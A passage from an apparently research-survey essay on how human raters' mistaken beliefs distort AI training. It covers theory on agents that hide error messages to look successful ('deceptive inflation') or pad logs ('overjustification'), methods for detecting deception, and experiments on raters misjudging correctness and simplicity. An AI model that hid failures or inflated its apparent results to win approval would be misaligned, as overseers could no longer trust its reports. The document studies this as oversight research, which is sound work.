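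More suspicion does not always help. Suppose CUDA installs successfully only 10% of the time, so the agent should stop after the driver and collect its 1 point. A rater who is 90% sure that a silent log hides a failure will value stopping at −4.4. The same rater will correctly value an attempt with error messages on at −2.5, because the log shows whether the installation failed. Training therefore selects an agent that makes the attempt, even though it will probably fail.

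This is overjustification, in which training selects an agent that is worse than the best one but that the rater underestimates by less. In another of the paper's examples, successful installations normally leave no message in the log, so a distrustful rater assumes the agent did nothing. Training then favours an agent that fills the log with details the rater would rather not read. Lang and colleagues compare it to a doctoral student who spends a whole weekly meeting proving that last week's work was done, leaving no time to plan what to do next.

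They proved that if no behaviour both looks best and is best, the selected agent must show deceptive inflation, overjustification or both. The selected agent looks better than the best agent but is worth less, so its perceived value minus its true value must be larger than the best agent's. That difference equals the average overestimate minus the average underestimate, so it can be larger only if the overestimate is higher or the underestimate is lower.

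The theorem therefore does little more than classify what goes wrong, without showing how often this happens or how bad it is. Li, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Agentic Deception via Evaluation-Side Partially Observable Games*, restate the point as an inequality: a worse agent can look best only if errors in its favour make up for its loss in true value. In the CUDA example, errors worth 1.5 points outweigh a loss of 0.5.

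The result also assumes that the same events always produce the same log, that raters supply unlimited comparisons and choose according to the Bradley-Terry formula, and that training finds the behaviour with the highest score. Lang and colleagues acknowledge that people do not follow this formula, but regard the assumption as optimistic because they expect real raters to cause problems at least as serious.

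The rater's beliefs also stay fixed during training. In practice, raters might notice that agents have begun to hide errors and become more suspicious. If a rater knew exactly how the agent behaves and reasoned perfectly, perceived and true value would match, even if the rater saw no log. Lang and colleagues consider this case unrealistic, but it shows that the harm comes from false beliefs about the agent, and that missing information matters because it lets those beliefs persist.

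The simulations used artificial raters who behaved as the theory assumes. In the CUDA example, the trained agent switched from hiding errors to reporting them at exactly the calculated level of suspicion. This result confirms the arithmetic, but the simulations included no human raters.

### Recovering the true goal

If developers knew what a rater believes on seeing each log, they could try to correct for it. Lang and colleagues worked out when this succeeds. From the rater's choices, developers can learn only averages of true values, weighted by the rater's beliefs. If two different goals would give every log the same average, developers cannot distinguish them with any amount of feedback. They can recover the goal if and only if no other goal would give the same averages, apart from goals that only add the same constant to everything.

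The CUDA example fails this test. A successful installation produces the same log whether or not the agent suppressed error messages, so the feedback determines only the average value of success with and without suppression. That feedback is consistent with a goal under which success with suppression is enormously valuable, and an agent trained towards that goal would keep hiding errors.

The example of the overfull log passes the test. A silent log in that example might mean that the agent succeeded quietly or that it did nothing. The rater's judgements of other logs determine the value of doing nothing, and the value of quiet success then follows from the average of the two.

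In four simulated cases where ordinary training produced bad behaviour, a method that accounted for the rater's beliefs found the best behaviour in three. Lang and colleagues attributed one of these successes to luck, because the feedback in that case did not determine the goal. They also proved that, if the goal is recoverable, small mistakes about a rater's beliefs cause only small mistakes about the goal. But someone would have to assign a probability to every sequence of events that could have produced each log, and people do not think in such detail.

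Lang and Forré (2025), in *Modeling Human Beliefs about AI Behavior for Scalable Oversight*, described AI behavior by a short list of properties instead of as a course of events. In one example, a rater judges code by whether it is valid, whether it is simple, and whether it contains syntax errors or a security vulnerability. Each property has a weight, which is negative for faults. The rater's score is the sum of the weights of the properties the rater believes the code has, with stronger properties counting for more. A developer who knows those beliefs can solve for the weights from the scores and apply them to the properties the code actually has.

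Suppose a rater gives 1 point to a program that seems valid and unremarkable but contains a vulnerability. If the rater misses every vulnerability in the data, the feedback contains no information about how bad vulnerabilities are, and a developer might even infer a goal that rewards them. Now suppose the rater notices a vulnerability in another program, otherwise identical to the first, and gives it −9, so the weight of a vulnerability must be −10. The developer can then lower the first program's score to −9 too, even though the rater never found its vulnerability.

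Raters therefore do not have to catch every error, but they must sometimes catch each kind. Lang and Forré proved a general version of this condition, in which suitable combinations of the properties raters believe they see must account for the properties that actually occur. This condition is much weaker than reliable judgement, but a rater who has never heard of the rule for centuries still fails it, because they never notice a violation.

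The method also needs a way to detect the vulnerability the rater missed. Lang and Forré suggest using the internal representations of a very capable AI model to identify the real properties of an output. To estimate what the rater believes, they would prompt the same model to think like a typical human evaluator, or use an earlier, less capable version of it. They describe this imitation of the rater as the most speculative part of their proposal, and they have not tested it.

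Li and colleagues object that earlier methods of this kind need someone to specify the possible beliefs by hand, which does not work for open-ended tasks. They instead train a second AI system to read the full record of an agent's work and point out deception. A verifier checks each accusation and penalises the agent for those it confirms. Their guarantee of honest behaviour requires the verifier's errors to be small, so the main difficulty is now judging the accusations accurately.

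### Not seeing and not understanding

The rater in the CUDA example would recognise an error message but never sees it. Many raters have the opposite problem. Lang and Forré mention someone who can read every line of an attempted proof but cannot tell whether it is correct.

The same mathematics applies to a rater who cannot see everything and a rater who sees everything but does not understand it, because both reward what they believe, which may be false. The theorem about deceptive inflation and overjustification holds for both, since it places no conditions on how raters form their beliefs. A subtle bug in fully visible code can have the same effect as a suppressed error message. Similarly, an agent might pass over the best solution for a worse one that the rater can follow, which is the counterpart of overjustification.

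The remedies differ, however. Switching the error messages back on would solve the problem in the CUDA example, but giving a novice the complete proof would not help. Missing information is also easier to model, because developers can withhold the same information from an AI model and use its guess in place of the rater's. If the rater instead has trouble understanding the code, an AI model that reads it may notice the vulnerability at once. The model would then have to imitate a misunderstanding it does not share, and it is unclear whether current methods can make it do this accurately.

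Both theories also assume that the rater's values are right and only their beliefs are wrong. They do not cover raters who do not know which properties matter. A developer who perfectly modelled Spolsky's beliefs about Excel's calendar would have inferred a goal that gave no weight to compatibility with Lotus, and would have trained a model that would break people's worksheets.

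## Experiments on judging correctness outside one's knowledge

The damage that raters' mistakes do in training depends on how common the mistakes are and whether different raters make the same ones. Experiments can measure both if the experimenter knows the right answers. In most of these experiments, raters have no AI system to question, and they judge whether a solution is right rather than whether it is simple.

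### Graduate science questions

Rein and colleagues designed GPQA, a set of 448 multiple-choice questions, to be hard to answer with a search engine. Specialists in biology, physics and chemistry wrote the questions, each with four options, so guessing would get 25% right. *Sanity Checks for Long-Form Hallucination Detection* (2026) reports that highly skilled people from outside the relevant field got 34% right, although they spent more than half an hour on average with unrestricted access to the web. People who had or were working towards a doctorate in the field got 65% right, or 74% after excluding questions they later recognised as flawed.

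If the outsiders knew some answers and guessed the rest at random, a score of 34% means they knew roughly 12% of the answers. The same calculation gives 53% for the specialists, or 65% without the flawed questions.

Answering these questions was close to judging someone else's solution, because the right answer was always one of the four options and the outsiders only had to recognise it. Their failure is evidence against the idea that people recognise a right answer when they see one. However, the options came without explanations. An explanation would have given the outsiders something to check, though a wrong option can have a convincing explanation too.

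### Short proofs

A reader of a short proof sees the whole solution, so hidden evidence can't explain a wrong verdict. In *Validations of Proofs Considered as Texts*, Selden and Selden (2003) showed four arguments for the same theorem, all written by other students, to eight undergraduates who were studying mathematics or preparing to teach it in secondary schools. The theorem, as Weber (2008) gives it, was that if 3 divides n², then 3 divides n. Only one of the four arguments proves it.

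An argument can fail even though every line in it is correct. Suppose someone tries to prove that if 3 divides n², then 3 divides n. They write n as 3k, work out that n² is 9k², and conclude that 3 divides n². A reader who checks only the algebra will find nothing wrong, but the argument proves the converse, that if 3 divides n, then 3 divides n².

According to Weber, the students at first did no better than chance, which was 50% because the only verdicts were "proof" and "not a proof". Someone who rejected all four arguments without reading them would have scored 75%. The students improved when the interview questions made them reflect on the arguments, so some of their early mistakes probably came from how they read rather than from a lack of mathematical knowledge.

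Selden and Selden concluded that the students focused on surface features. For instance, one argument had errors in unnecessary passages. Some students thought these errors were important, although they did not affect whether the argument was a proof.

In *Expert and Novice Approaches to Reading Mathematical Proofs*, Inglis and Alcock recorded the eye movements of beginning undergraduates and research mathematicians as they checked short proofs. The undergraduates spent a larger share of their time on surface features. The mathematicians more often looked back and forth between consecutive lines, which suggests that they were working out reasons the author had left unstated. For example, a proof may go from "3 divides n × n" to "3 divides n" without explanation. A reader has to notice that this step needs a reason before they can work out what it is (a prime that divides a product must divide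 one of the factors) and judge whether it applies.

Eye movements are useful evidence because people may not know how they check things. Several mathematicians had told Weber that they first skim a proof for its overall structure, but none of them did so when he asked them to think aloud while checking proofs.

Mathematicians judge proofs better than students do, but they do not always agree. Selden and Selden described their agreement as remarkably uniform but did not test it. Weber gave eight mathematicians the same four short arguments in elementary number theory. They were unanimous about two, one dissented on another, and two dissented on the last, so 3 of the 32 verdicts (about 9%) were dissents. Inglis and Alcock also found disagreement over short proofs. An experimenter who treated one mathematician's verdicts as ground truth would therefore sometimes mark a correct rater wrong.

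Inglis and Alcock also review earlier work on what misleads students. In one study, most successful undergraduates knew that a list of examples is not a proof, but many accepted invalid deductive arguments. In another, schoolchildren expected algebraic arguments to get the best marks from their teacher, even when the algebra was nonsense.

### Medical advice

Lay people who ask medical questions online are in a similar position to these students, with more at stake. In *People over trust AI-generated medical responses*, Shekar, Pataranutaporn and colleagues (2024) collected 150 questions and doctors' replies from the website HealthTap and had GPT-3, a 2020 language model, answer the same questions. Four physicians judged whether each AI answer was accurate, choosing "yes", "maybe" or "no". Based on their combined scores, 56% of the answers counted as high accuracy and 44% as low.

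In one experiment, 96 members of the public each read ten questions and answers without knowing who had written the answers. They called 95% of the high-accuracy AI answers valid, compared with 87% of the low-accuracy AI answers and 81% of the answers written by doctors. Raters who could not tell good AI answers from bad would approve both equally often, and these raters' approval rates for the two differed by eight percentage points.

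Lay raters' approval carries almost no information about whether an AI answer is accurate. Low-accuracy answers make up 44% of the full set of AI answers and about 42% of those that lay raters approve.

The participants rated their understanding of the low-accuracy AI answers at 4.5 out of 5 on average, compared with 4.0 for the doctors' answers, some of which were terse or garbled. In a separate experiment, 98 other people guessed whether a doctor or an AI system had written each answer. They were right about half the time, which is about what chance would give, and they were about as confident when wrong as when right.

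The 87% figure is not quite a false positive rate, because low-accuracy answers were not always wrong. An answer with one "yes" and three "maybes" fell into that group, although no physician had rejected it. The physicians who set this standard also knew they were judging AI answers, which may have made them stricter and led them to mark down acceptable ones. Three of them later rated the doctors' answers too, and they scored the AI answers significantly lower for accuracy than the doctors'. Six other physicians who did not know the sources found no significant difference.

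The physicians' verdicts served as the answer key, so the study cannot measure how often physicians accept bad advice. GPT-3 is also long out of date. Newer models make fewer mistakes of this kind, but those that remain may be no easier for a lay reader to spot.

### Tone, length and labels

If raters cannot check the content of an answer, they may judge it by how it sounds. To test this, Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo (2023), in *Human Feedback is not Gold Standard*, gave language models hidden instructions to answer in different tones, such as cautious and uncertain, as if they did not know the topic, or authoritative and persuasive. Crowdworkers, who were told to check facts using Wikipedia or Google, then marked each answer for several kinds of error. The researchers carefully checked a sample of the answers themselves.

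| Tone | Answers crowdworkers marked as factually wrong | Answers the researchers found factually wrong | Share of wrong answers missed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cautious | 7.1% | 12.5% | at least 43% |
| No instruction | 4.3% | 20.3% | at least 79% |
| Assertive | 2.2% | 24.6% | at least 91% |

The last column follows from the other two if the researchers' sample was typical. Even if every answer the crowdworkers marked really was wrong, they caught at most 2.2 of every 24.6 wrong assertive answers. The last column therefore gives minimum false positive rates. Using several raters did not prevent these false positives, because the researchers combined the raters' marks by majority, so an error that only one person noticed usually did not count.

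The researchers checked only 300 answers across five styles, about 60 in each, so their own error rates are rough. They also knew what they were testing. The cautious answers tended to be shorter and to make fewer claims, which left less to get wrong. Still, the difference between crowdworkers and researchers is too large for a few disputed cases to explain.

The researchers sometimes slipped in an answer to a different question, and the crowdworkers were careful enough to rate it below the genuine answer more than 97% of the time. But they missed many inconsistencies, where an answer misrepresented something in the request. They marked 5.0% of ordinary answers as inconsistent, while the researchers marked 15.2%. Their rates for irrelevant material were much closer to the researchers'. Everything they needed to find the inconsistencies was on the screen, so lack of knowledge cannot fully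 explain why they missed them. Most raters probably don't make the effort to compare an answer with the request line by line.

Crowdworkers who saw an answer to the wrong question marked it as less factual as well as less relevant, although its facts were no worse. A rater who dislikes an answer for one reason may therefore report errors it does not contain.

Length can have a similar effect even on experienced judges. *Measuring Judgment Quality in Natural-Language Explanations* (Karvetski, Huang and colleagues, 2026) used a forecasting tournament from 2011 to 2015. Forecasters gave probabilities for world events and explained their reasons, and other forecasters rated how useful the explanations were without seeing the probabilities. Nobody knew the outcomes yet, but the raters had made forecasts on the same questions.

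Across 5,190 explanations, the average rating correlated at only 0.07 with the accuracy of the forecast, where 0 means no relation and 1 a perfect one. Ratings correlated at 0.62 with a measure of length, although length was almost unrelated to accuracy. Extreme confidence was one of the clearest signs of a poor forecast, but raters gave it almost no weight.

A single event is a noisy test of a forecast, since a sensible forecast of 80% looks bad whenever the less likely outcome occurs. Even an automated score that Karvetski and colleagues built from dozens of reasoning patterns had a correlation of only 0.23 with accuracy. When they averaged human ratings over at least ten explanations by the same forecaster, the ratings' correlation with accuracy rose to 0.40, so the raters were much better at recognising good forecasters than at judging individual forecasts.

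Raters also did better in a second study of 42,809 explanations. Their ratings correlated with accuracy at 0.19, slightly above the automated score's 0.16. Raters in the first study checked explanations against a list of good forecasting practices, while those in the second rated how helpful an explanation was for updating their own forecast. The change of question may have helped, but the forecasters and topics also differed.

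*Plausibility as Failure* (2025) describes evaluators of AI answers who relied on length and the number of references, and who merged many separate criteria into a few intuitive judgements. The best counter-evidence comes from *Inside the Unfair Judge* (2026), a study of AI systems that grade answers. Three computer science graduate students compared pairs of answers with identical main text, where one answer also had a surface marker of a kind that lowers the score an AI judge gives. Their ratings stayed within 0.3 points of "equivalent" on a five-point scale. Competent raters can evidently ignore such markers when they see the same answer with and without them. But crowdworkers who read an assertive answer have no cautious version of the same text to compare it with.

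The supposed author of an answer can also affect how much people trust it. In *Label Over Logic?* (2026), a study of how people judge fallacious arguments, participants trusted comments labelled as human-written more than those labelled as AI-written. In Shekar and colleagues' medical study, labels made little difference overall, though the label "doctor" made high-accuracy AI answers, but not low-accuracy ones, seem more trustworthy.

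Psychologists have shown for decades that an irrelevant third option can change which of two others people prefer, and that an arbitrary number can shift their estimates towards it. But Voudouris, Roberts-Gaal and colleagues note in *The Cognitive Science of AI Alignment* that researchers have rarely extended this work to the evaluation of open-ended text.

### Experts who agree and are wrong

Expertise helps only if it covers the question. Companies often run A/B tests, in which they show two versions of a web page to different visitors and count which version sells more. *The Judge Knows When It Knows* (2026) reports an exploratory study in which professionals who design such tests looked at 50 past pairs and chose the version they thought had won. The study excluded anyone who had read the published results closely.

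The professionals were right 48.5% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. Their more confident picks were right 49.3% of the time. A majority vote of 15 of them chose the winner in 24 of the 50 cases.

If they had all been guessing independently, they would also have disagreed with one another about half the time. They did not. Their average agreement, measured by Cohen's kappa, was 0.53. James (2026), in *Counting on Consensus*, gives the formula

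κ = (observed agreement − agreement expected by chance) / (1 − agreement expected by chance)

so that 0 means no more agreement than chance would produce and 1 means perfect agreement. If each professional picked the two versions about equally often, a kappa of 0.53 means that two of them gave the same answer about 76% of the time. They evidently shared ideas about what makes a page sell, and on these pairs the ideas were no better than a coin.

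Shared ideas also explain why the vote did not help. If n people's judgements have an average correlation of ρ, they are equivalent to roughly n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ) independent judgements. For 15 people with a correlation of 0.54, this is about 1.8 independent judgements. With only 50 pairs, the professionals' true accuracy could be somewhat above or below chance, but their strong agreement is more certain.

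Experts in other settings notice only some errors. In *EduPanel* (2026), education experts reviewed an AI system's assessments of teaching videos, including some with errors that the researchers had planted. The experts objected to 44% of the planted errors, compared with 10% of the correct assessments. They rarely changed their own ratings, doing so 17% of the time when the AI system was right and 21% of the time when it was wrong.

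### Research ideas before and after the work

Reviewers of a research proposal may know the field well but lack the evidence that only the experiments can provide. Si, Hashimoto and Yang (2025), in *The Ideation–Execution Gap*, measured how much this missing evidence matters. In an earlier study, experts in language technology had rated research ideas from an AI system based on Claude 3.5 Sonnet higher than ideas from human researchers, without knowing which were which. Si and colleagues then recruited 43 researchers and randomly assigned each one an idea to carry out, 24 from the AI system and 19 from people.

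The researchers spent an average of 103 hours each and wrote short papers about the results. They could change details such as the data, but not the central method. A new group of 58 experts reviewed the papers and code, again without knowing where the ideas came from.

| Average score out of 10 | AI ideas, before | AI ideas, after | Human ideas, before | Human ideas, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
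| Novelty | 5.8 | 4.7 | 4.9 | 4.9 |
| Excitement | 5.7 | 3.9 | 4.4 | 4.5 |
| Effectiveness | 6.0 | 4.1 | 4.8 | 4.8 |
| Overall | 5.4 | 3.4 | 4.6 | 4.0 |

Scores for the AI ideas fell significantly more than scores for the human ideas on every measure. After the work, the AI ideas scored slightly lower than the human ideas, but that difference could be due to chance because there were so few projects.

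The reviewers' comments suggest a reason. Reviewers of the proposals often assumed that the method would work, and one wrote that a proposal would make a solid paper "assuming the experiments are successful and thorough". Reviewers of the finished papers could see whether the method had worked. They also noticed problems that the earlier reviewers had mostly overlooked, such as missing comparisons with existing methods and heavy computing requirements. Reviewers praised some AI proposals for ambitious plans that turned out to be impractical. Six of them included human evaluations, which the researchers replaced with automatic ones to save time and money. Leaving out those six did not change the result.

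The experts' initial scores did not identify which proposals would succeed, even though the average scores for human ideas hardly changed on three of the four measures. The correlation between effectiveness scores before and after the work was 0.02 for human ideas and 0.17 for AI ideas. For overall scores, the correlations were 0.16 and −0.09, respectively. With about 20 ideas in each group, a correlation would have to exceed roughly 0.4 to be distinguishable from chance, so the study could have missed a modest relationship, but a strong one is unlikely.

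All the reviewers were experts, so there is no comparison with lay people. The ideas came from a narrow area, new ways of prompting language models, where an experiment takes months at most. The later scores were still opinions, although reviewers based them on actual results.

Later events do not always settle whether a judgement was correct. In *Historical Backtesting for Scientific Question Discovery*, Mao (2026) proposed grading research questions by what scientists later did with them. Two people read astronomy questions alongside later papers and recorded whether those papers had answered each question, partly addressed it, raised it again or ignored it. Their agreement was low, with a kappa of 0.17. Leading AI models agreed with one another much more (0.60), but that does not show that they were right. Cotra had hoped that hindsight could supply ground truth that no expert had in advance.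 That works for share prices, which anyone can look up, but someone still has to judge whether later research has answered a question.

### Fixed solutions

In all these experiments, the solutions were fixed before the raters saw them, and any mistakes were either accidental or planted by an experimenter. None of the experiments included a search for mistakes that raters would accept, but training on raters' approval may amount to such a search.

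The results show how much a false positive rate depends on the solutions. Crowdworkers in Hosking and colleagues' experiment missed at least 43% of the wrong answers written in a cautious tone and at least 91% of those written in an assertive one. A one-sentence instruction to the model produced that difference, and nobody had tested many instructions to find the most effective one.

Diamond, the hardest subset of GPQA, contains 198 questions that both specialist checkers answered correctly and most outsiders got wrong. Outsiders will score worse on Diamond than on the full set because its questions were selected using their mistakes. Training on raters' approval could similarly select wrong answers that raters mistakenly approve.

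## Experiments on judging simplicity

People who call one solution simpler than another may mean that it is shorter, easier to read, more familiar or free of unnecessary parts. These meanings can favour different solutions. Suppose a program adds up the whole numbers from 1 to n. One version loops through the numbers, adding each to a running total. Another calculates n(n + 1)/2, which gives the same answer. The formula is shorter, but someone who has never seen it will find the loop easier to read, while a mathematician may find the formula more familiar. Neither version has unnecessary parts.

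Without understanding the problem, a rater can count lines and tell from experience whether code is familiar or easy to read. But the rater has to know the problem to judge whether a part is unnecessary, because that depends on the requirement, as with the leap-year exceptions.

### The shortest program

Length is the easiest of these meanings to define exactly. The description length of an output, also called its Kolmogorov complexity, is the length of the shortest program that produces it. A row of a million 1s has a short description because a one-line loop can print it. A million random digits usually have no description much shorter than the digits themselves. *Ockham's Razor Cuts to the Root* lists this measure among several formal definitions of simplicity.

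Statisticians use a related measure, minimum description length, to choose between theories. They add the length of the theory to the length of whatever it leaves unexplained in the data. A curve that passes through every point on a graph leaves nothing unexplained, but writing it down may take as many numbers as there are points. Lombrozo (2007), in *Simplicity and probability in causal explanation*, explains that this penalty on length is useful because complex theories can fit accidents in the data and then predict new data badly.

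No general procedure can confirm that a program is the shortest one for its job. Suppose such a procedure existed and took ten thousand characters to write. A programmer could then write a search program that applies the procedure to every possible program in order of length and runs the first one that passes and is over a million characters long. The search would eventually find one, because there are infinitely many possible outputs and only a limited number of programs of a million characters or fewer. But the search program would be little more than ten thousand characters long, and it would produce the same output as the program it found. The program it found would therefore not be the shortest, which contradicts the assumption that the procedure works.

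People can still determine whether a program is the shortest in some small cases by trying every shorter one. Showing that a program is not the shortest is easier, since it takes only one shorter program that works. But a rater who doesn't know the requirement may be unable to tell whether the shorter program works. A program can also be longer than necessary even if removing any part would break it. For example, the loop that adds up the numbers is longer than the formula, but it needs every step.

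### A preference for fewer causes

Psychologists have mostly studied simplicity in explanations, where they can count the causes. Lombrozo asked students to explain an alien's two symptoms. One disease caused both symptoms, and two other diseases each caused one of them. When the students did not know how common the diseases were, 96% chose the single disease as the most satisfying explanation. This may have been sound reasoning, because having one disease is usually more likely than having two.

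In a second experiment, Lombrozo told 144 students how many of the planet's 750 aliens had each disease. In one version, 50 aliens had the disease that causes both symptoms, while 610 and 620 had the other two. If aliens catch the other two independently, about 504 have both (610 × 620 / 750), ten times as many as have the single disease. Even so, 39% of the students who saw these numbers chose the single disease.

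| Two diseases compared with one | Students who chose one disease |
|---|---|
| 15 times less likely | 94% |
| 1.1 times as likely | 89% |
| 1.5 times as likely | 61% |
| Twice as likely | 67% |
| 10 times as likely | 39% |

Lombrozo estimated that the students behaved as if, before considering the numbers, they thought the simpler explanation was about four times as likely as the other. The two-disease explanation therefore had to be about four times as likely before half of them would choose it. Each row of the table represents only 18 students, so the true factor could be between about two and six. In a separate mathematics problem, 69% of the students could calculate the chance of having two diseases, but they were not significantly more likely than the others to choose the two-disease explanation.

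The preference largely disappeared when Lombrozo did the calculation for participants. She told a new group that about 73 aliens had both diseases, compared with 50 who had the single one, and only 17% chose the single disease, down from 61% in the earlier experiment. Asking for the most likely explanation instead of the most satisfying one lowered the figure only from 61% to 46%, a drop that could be due to chance. People seem to rely on simplicity when they have no direct way to compare the alternatives, and a rater who does not understand the problem is often in that position.

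Choosing a simple explanation may also change how people remember the evidence. In another of Lombrozo's experiments, 108 students watched slides of aliens with and without each disease, then estimated how common each disease was. When the two-disease explanation was twice as likely as the single-disease one, students who had nevertheless chosen the single disease estimated that 19% of aliens had it. The other students estimated 8%, and the true figure was about 7%.

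In a study of 544 adults, *Causal Structure and Probability Information Modulate the Preference for Simple Explanations* found that people strongly preferred one cause over two when there were two separate effects to explain. The preference was modest when two causes had to combine to produce a single effect, and it reversed under a third arrangement. A rater's preference for simple solutions may therefore depend on how the parts of a solution fit together as well as on how many there are.

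### Thinking that one understands

Raters who call a part unnecessary are relying on their own understanding of the problem, which people tend to overestimate. *Understanding, fast and shallow* describes the classic demonstration, by Leonid Rozenblit and Frank Keil (2002). They taught participants to use a seven-point scale of understanding, with examples of shallow, partial and deep knowledge, then asked them to rate how well they understood 48 items, such as zippers and can openers. For four of these, participants wrote a step-by-step explanation of how the item works, answered a question that required understanding it, and read an expert's explanation. When they rated their understanding again, their ratings fell.

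The overestimate was larger for mechanisms than for film plots, facts such as capital cities, or procedures such as cooking pasta. Later studies found it in experts as well as novices. *Subjective Understanding is Reduced by Mechanistic Framing* suggests that this may happen because people confuse knowing how to operate a device with knowing how its parts work together. A person who uses a spreadsheet every day could easily make this mistake about its code. *Illusions of Understanding in the Sciences* suggests another reason, that people feel they already know what they could easily get from a search engine or an AI system.

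Ease of reading can affect judgements too. Rolf Reber and Norbert Schwarz (1999) showed statements such as "Osorno is in Chile" in colours that were easy or hard to read to people, who were more likely to judge the easily read ones true. Tidy layout and clear variable names could make a program seem correct or simple in the same way, though they also help a reader who checks it.

### Measuring the complexity of code

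Software developers have tried to replace such impressions with measurements. One common metric, cyclomatic complexity, is the number of points where a program can branch, plus one. Two examples from METR's *Research Update* (2025) show how such measurements can succeed or fail. METR, a research organisation that tests AI systems, gave 18 tasks from two open-source projects to an agent running Claude 3.7 Sonnet and compared its code with the code people had written for the same tasks.

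One task was to write a function that cuts a section out of a text without splitting emoji and other characters that a computer stores in several pieces. The agent's function passed all the tests. METR judged it functionally identical to the human version but more verbose, because it unnecessarily checked the types of its inputs and did its own counting instead of using a function the project already had. The agent's code has 15 decision points and the human code has 9, so the metric matches METR's judgment.

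The other task concerned Hypothesis, a tool that generates data for testing programs. A user wanted it to accept type aliases, alternative names for kinds of data. The agent's code has one decision point and simply looks up what the alias stands for, then generates data of that kind. The human version has three decision points because it first checks whether the user has set up their own way of generating data for that alias. The agent's code is shorter and simpler by the metric, but it is wrong because it ignores the user's settings. The original request did not mention those settings, so a rater who had read only the request could easily have mistaken the extra lines in the human version for clutter.

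Metrics are also poor at predicting whether people will understand code. In *Automatically Assessing Code Understandability* (2017), Simone Scalabrino and colleagues asked 46 people to study short pieces of code, and measured how well the participants understood the code and how long they took. None of the metrics they tried, including those that developers use for readability and complexity, captured understandability. The participants' own impressions are not a safe substitute, since a reader can find code clear and still misunderstand it.

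### What maintainers reject

Maintainers, who decide which changes a software project accepts, know requirements that outsiders don't, and they can find much lacking in a solution that passes every test. In the 2025 study, METR's staff reviewed 15 of the agent's changes and found none that a project could accept as it stood. Four of the 15 had passed all the tests. None of these four came with adequate tests of its own, three had formatting problems, and two had other quality problems, such as verbose or brittle code.

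In a larger study, METR's *Many SWE-bench-Passing PRs Would Not Be Merged into Main* (2026), four maintainers from three projects reviewed 296 changes by five AI models. Most of these changes had passed the tests in SWE-bench Verified, a popular collection of programming tasks. The maintainers also reviewed 47 changes written by people, which their projects had accepted years earlier, and would have accepted only 68% of them again. They did not know whether a person or an AI system had written each change.

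METR divided each model's acceptance rate by that 68%, so a rate of 34% became a score of 50%. After this adjustment, the maintainers would still have rejected about half of the AI changes that passed the tests. Some rejected changes did not solve the problem or broke other code, which the tests had failed to detect. Others were verbose or did not follow the project's standards. METR put verbosity and poor style in one category, so the study does not show how often maintainers objected to unnecessary parts.

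The gap between tests and maintainers ranged from 18 percentage points at one project to 43 at another. Only one maintainer reviewed code for the project with the largest gap, so the difference may reflect that person's standards more than the project's. The maintainers had no automated tools for checking the code, and the agents could not respond to comments, which human programmers usually can. The newest model tested was Claude Sonnet 4.5, from 2025. METR thought better instructions might fix many of the faults.

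Cognition, which makes the coding agent Devin, has tried to write down maintainers' standards. *Introducing FrontierCode* (Lu, Pan and colleagues, 2026) describes a benchmark for which maintainers of 36 projects set the criteria. They marked some as blockers, which a change must meet to score at all. One criterion is scope, meaning that a change should alter only what it needs to. The benchmark enforces this with limits on the number of lines and files, and sometimes with an AI model that checks where the edits are. This comes close to testing for unnecessary parts, though only within the change, not the whole program.

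Maintainers may also reject code that behaves as they want. In one FrontierCode task, a model had to write a function for printing warnings and use it throughout a program. For warnings of several lines, Claude Opus 4.8 used the new function for the first line and printed the rest directly. The output was the same as if it had used the function for every line, because both methods sent text to the same place. But if someone later changed where the function sends warnings, only the first line would go to the new place. The maintainer required the new function for the whole warning. A rater who ran both versions would see no difference, and would have to know how programmers might later change the code to understand the maintainer's requirement.

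Cognition's *FrontierCode 2.0* (October 2026) put more weight on thoroughness, which means meeting unstated requirements that a programmer should infer. For example, if a request mentions a bug in one part of a program and the same bug exists in another, a thorough solution fixes both. A rater who knows about only one bug sees the second fix as outside the scope of the request and the less thorough solution as simpler.

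Claude Opus 5.5 had the highest score, 45.5%, when the benchmark was released. The score is a weighted total of many criteria, and a change that fails any blocker gets zero, so the score is not the percentage of changes that maintainers would accept. Audits often found that code the maintainers had accepted handled subtle cases badly. In one audit, an AI agent found a security vulnerability. In 80% of the tasks, the benchmark's reference solution differs from the one the project had accepted.

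### Asking what each part is for

Raters may be able to spot needless complexity without fully understanding the problem, by asking what each part of a solution does. The students in Lombrozo's experiments were good at this. They could have said that the alien had both the disease that causes both symptoms and one of the other diseases, which would have explained everything but included an unnecessary cause. Nobody chose such an answer and gave a reason suggesting they meant it. In the first experiment, 39% of those who chose the single disease explained that it was enough to account for both symptoms.

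The method can also work on code. The agent's function for cutting text counts the places where one character ends and another begins, adds one, and checks whether the result is zero. The result can never be zero, so the check does nothing. A rater can work this out without knowing how computers store emoji. The human version also has an unnecessary step. It shortens the requested section if that section extends past the end of the text, but the loop that follows stops there anyway.

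These parts never affect the function's output, so they are unnecessary under any requirement about that output. A part that affects the output in some cases is harder to judge, because the rater has to know whether those cases matter. In a third task from METR's 2025 study, a function had to perform an action on every item in a list, and the agent added a check that skips empty places. METR's reviewer could see what the check did but could not tell from the instructions whether it should be there. The human version had no such check, and the tests did not cover empty places.

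Lombrozo's students knew everything the explanation had to cover, because the questionnaire listed both symptoms and described what each disease did. A rater often lacks this kind of information but can ask a program's author for it, and can test some of the answers by deleting a part of the program and running it. But if the author forgets to mention a requirement, as the user of Hypothesis did, the rater may wrongly conclude that a part has no purpose.

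### An experiment on raters and simplicity

No published study seems to hold the solutions fixed, vary how well raters understand the problem, and ask which solution is simpler. Lombrozo's experiment with the number of aliens who had both diseases comes closest. She kept the explanations the same and gave one group more information, but she asked which explanation was most satisfying, not which was simpler.

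Researchers could run such a study with pairs of short programs that accept only a few hundred possible inputs, so that they could try every input and establish which parts are unnecessary. In each pair, one program would have a check that the other lacks. The researchers would write two requirements for the pair, one that makes the check unnecessary and one that makes it essential, as one could for the leap-year functions. They would then randomly assign raters who can read code to three groups. The first group would read the full requirement, the second only a title, and the third a requirement that leaves out the condition that makes the check matter, with no sign that anything is missing.

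Raters who see only the title cannot know which requirement applies. If they always choose one of the two programs, they will be right half the time overall, whatever rule they use. But if they confidently picked the shorter program 90% of the time, that would show they were treating length as simplicity. The group with the incomplete requirement is most like real raters who do not know which properties matter. It would probably be more confident than the title-only group, but no more accurate.

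The researchers could ask half of each group to write down what every part does before choosing. If Rozenblit and Keil's result carries over, this should lower the raters' confidence, and it might help them notice that they cannot explain the check. Some pairs should include a part that never affects the output, to measure how much raters can find from the code alone. In other pairs, the two programs should differ only in layout and variable names. Both programs then have the same number of parts, so a rater who calls one simpler is judging how easy it is to read.

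## What models learn from raters' approval

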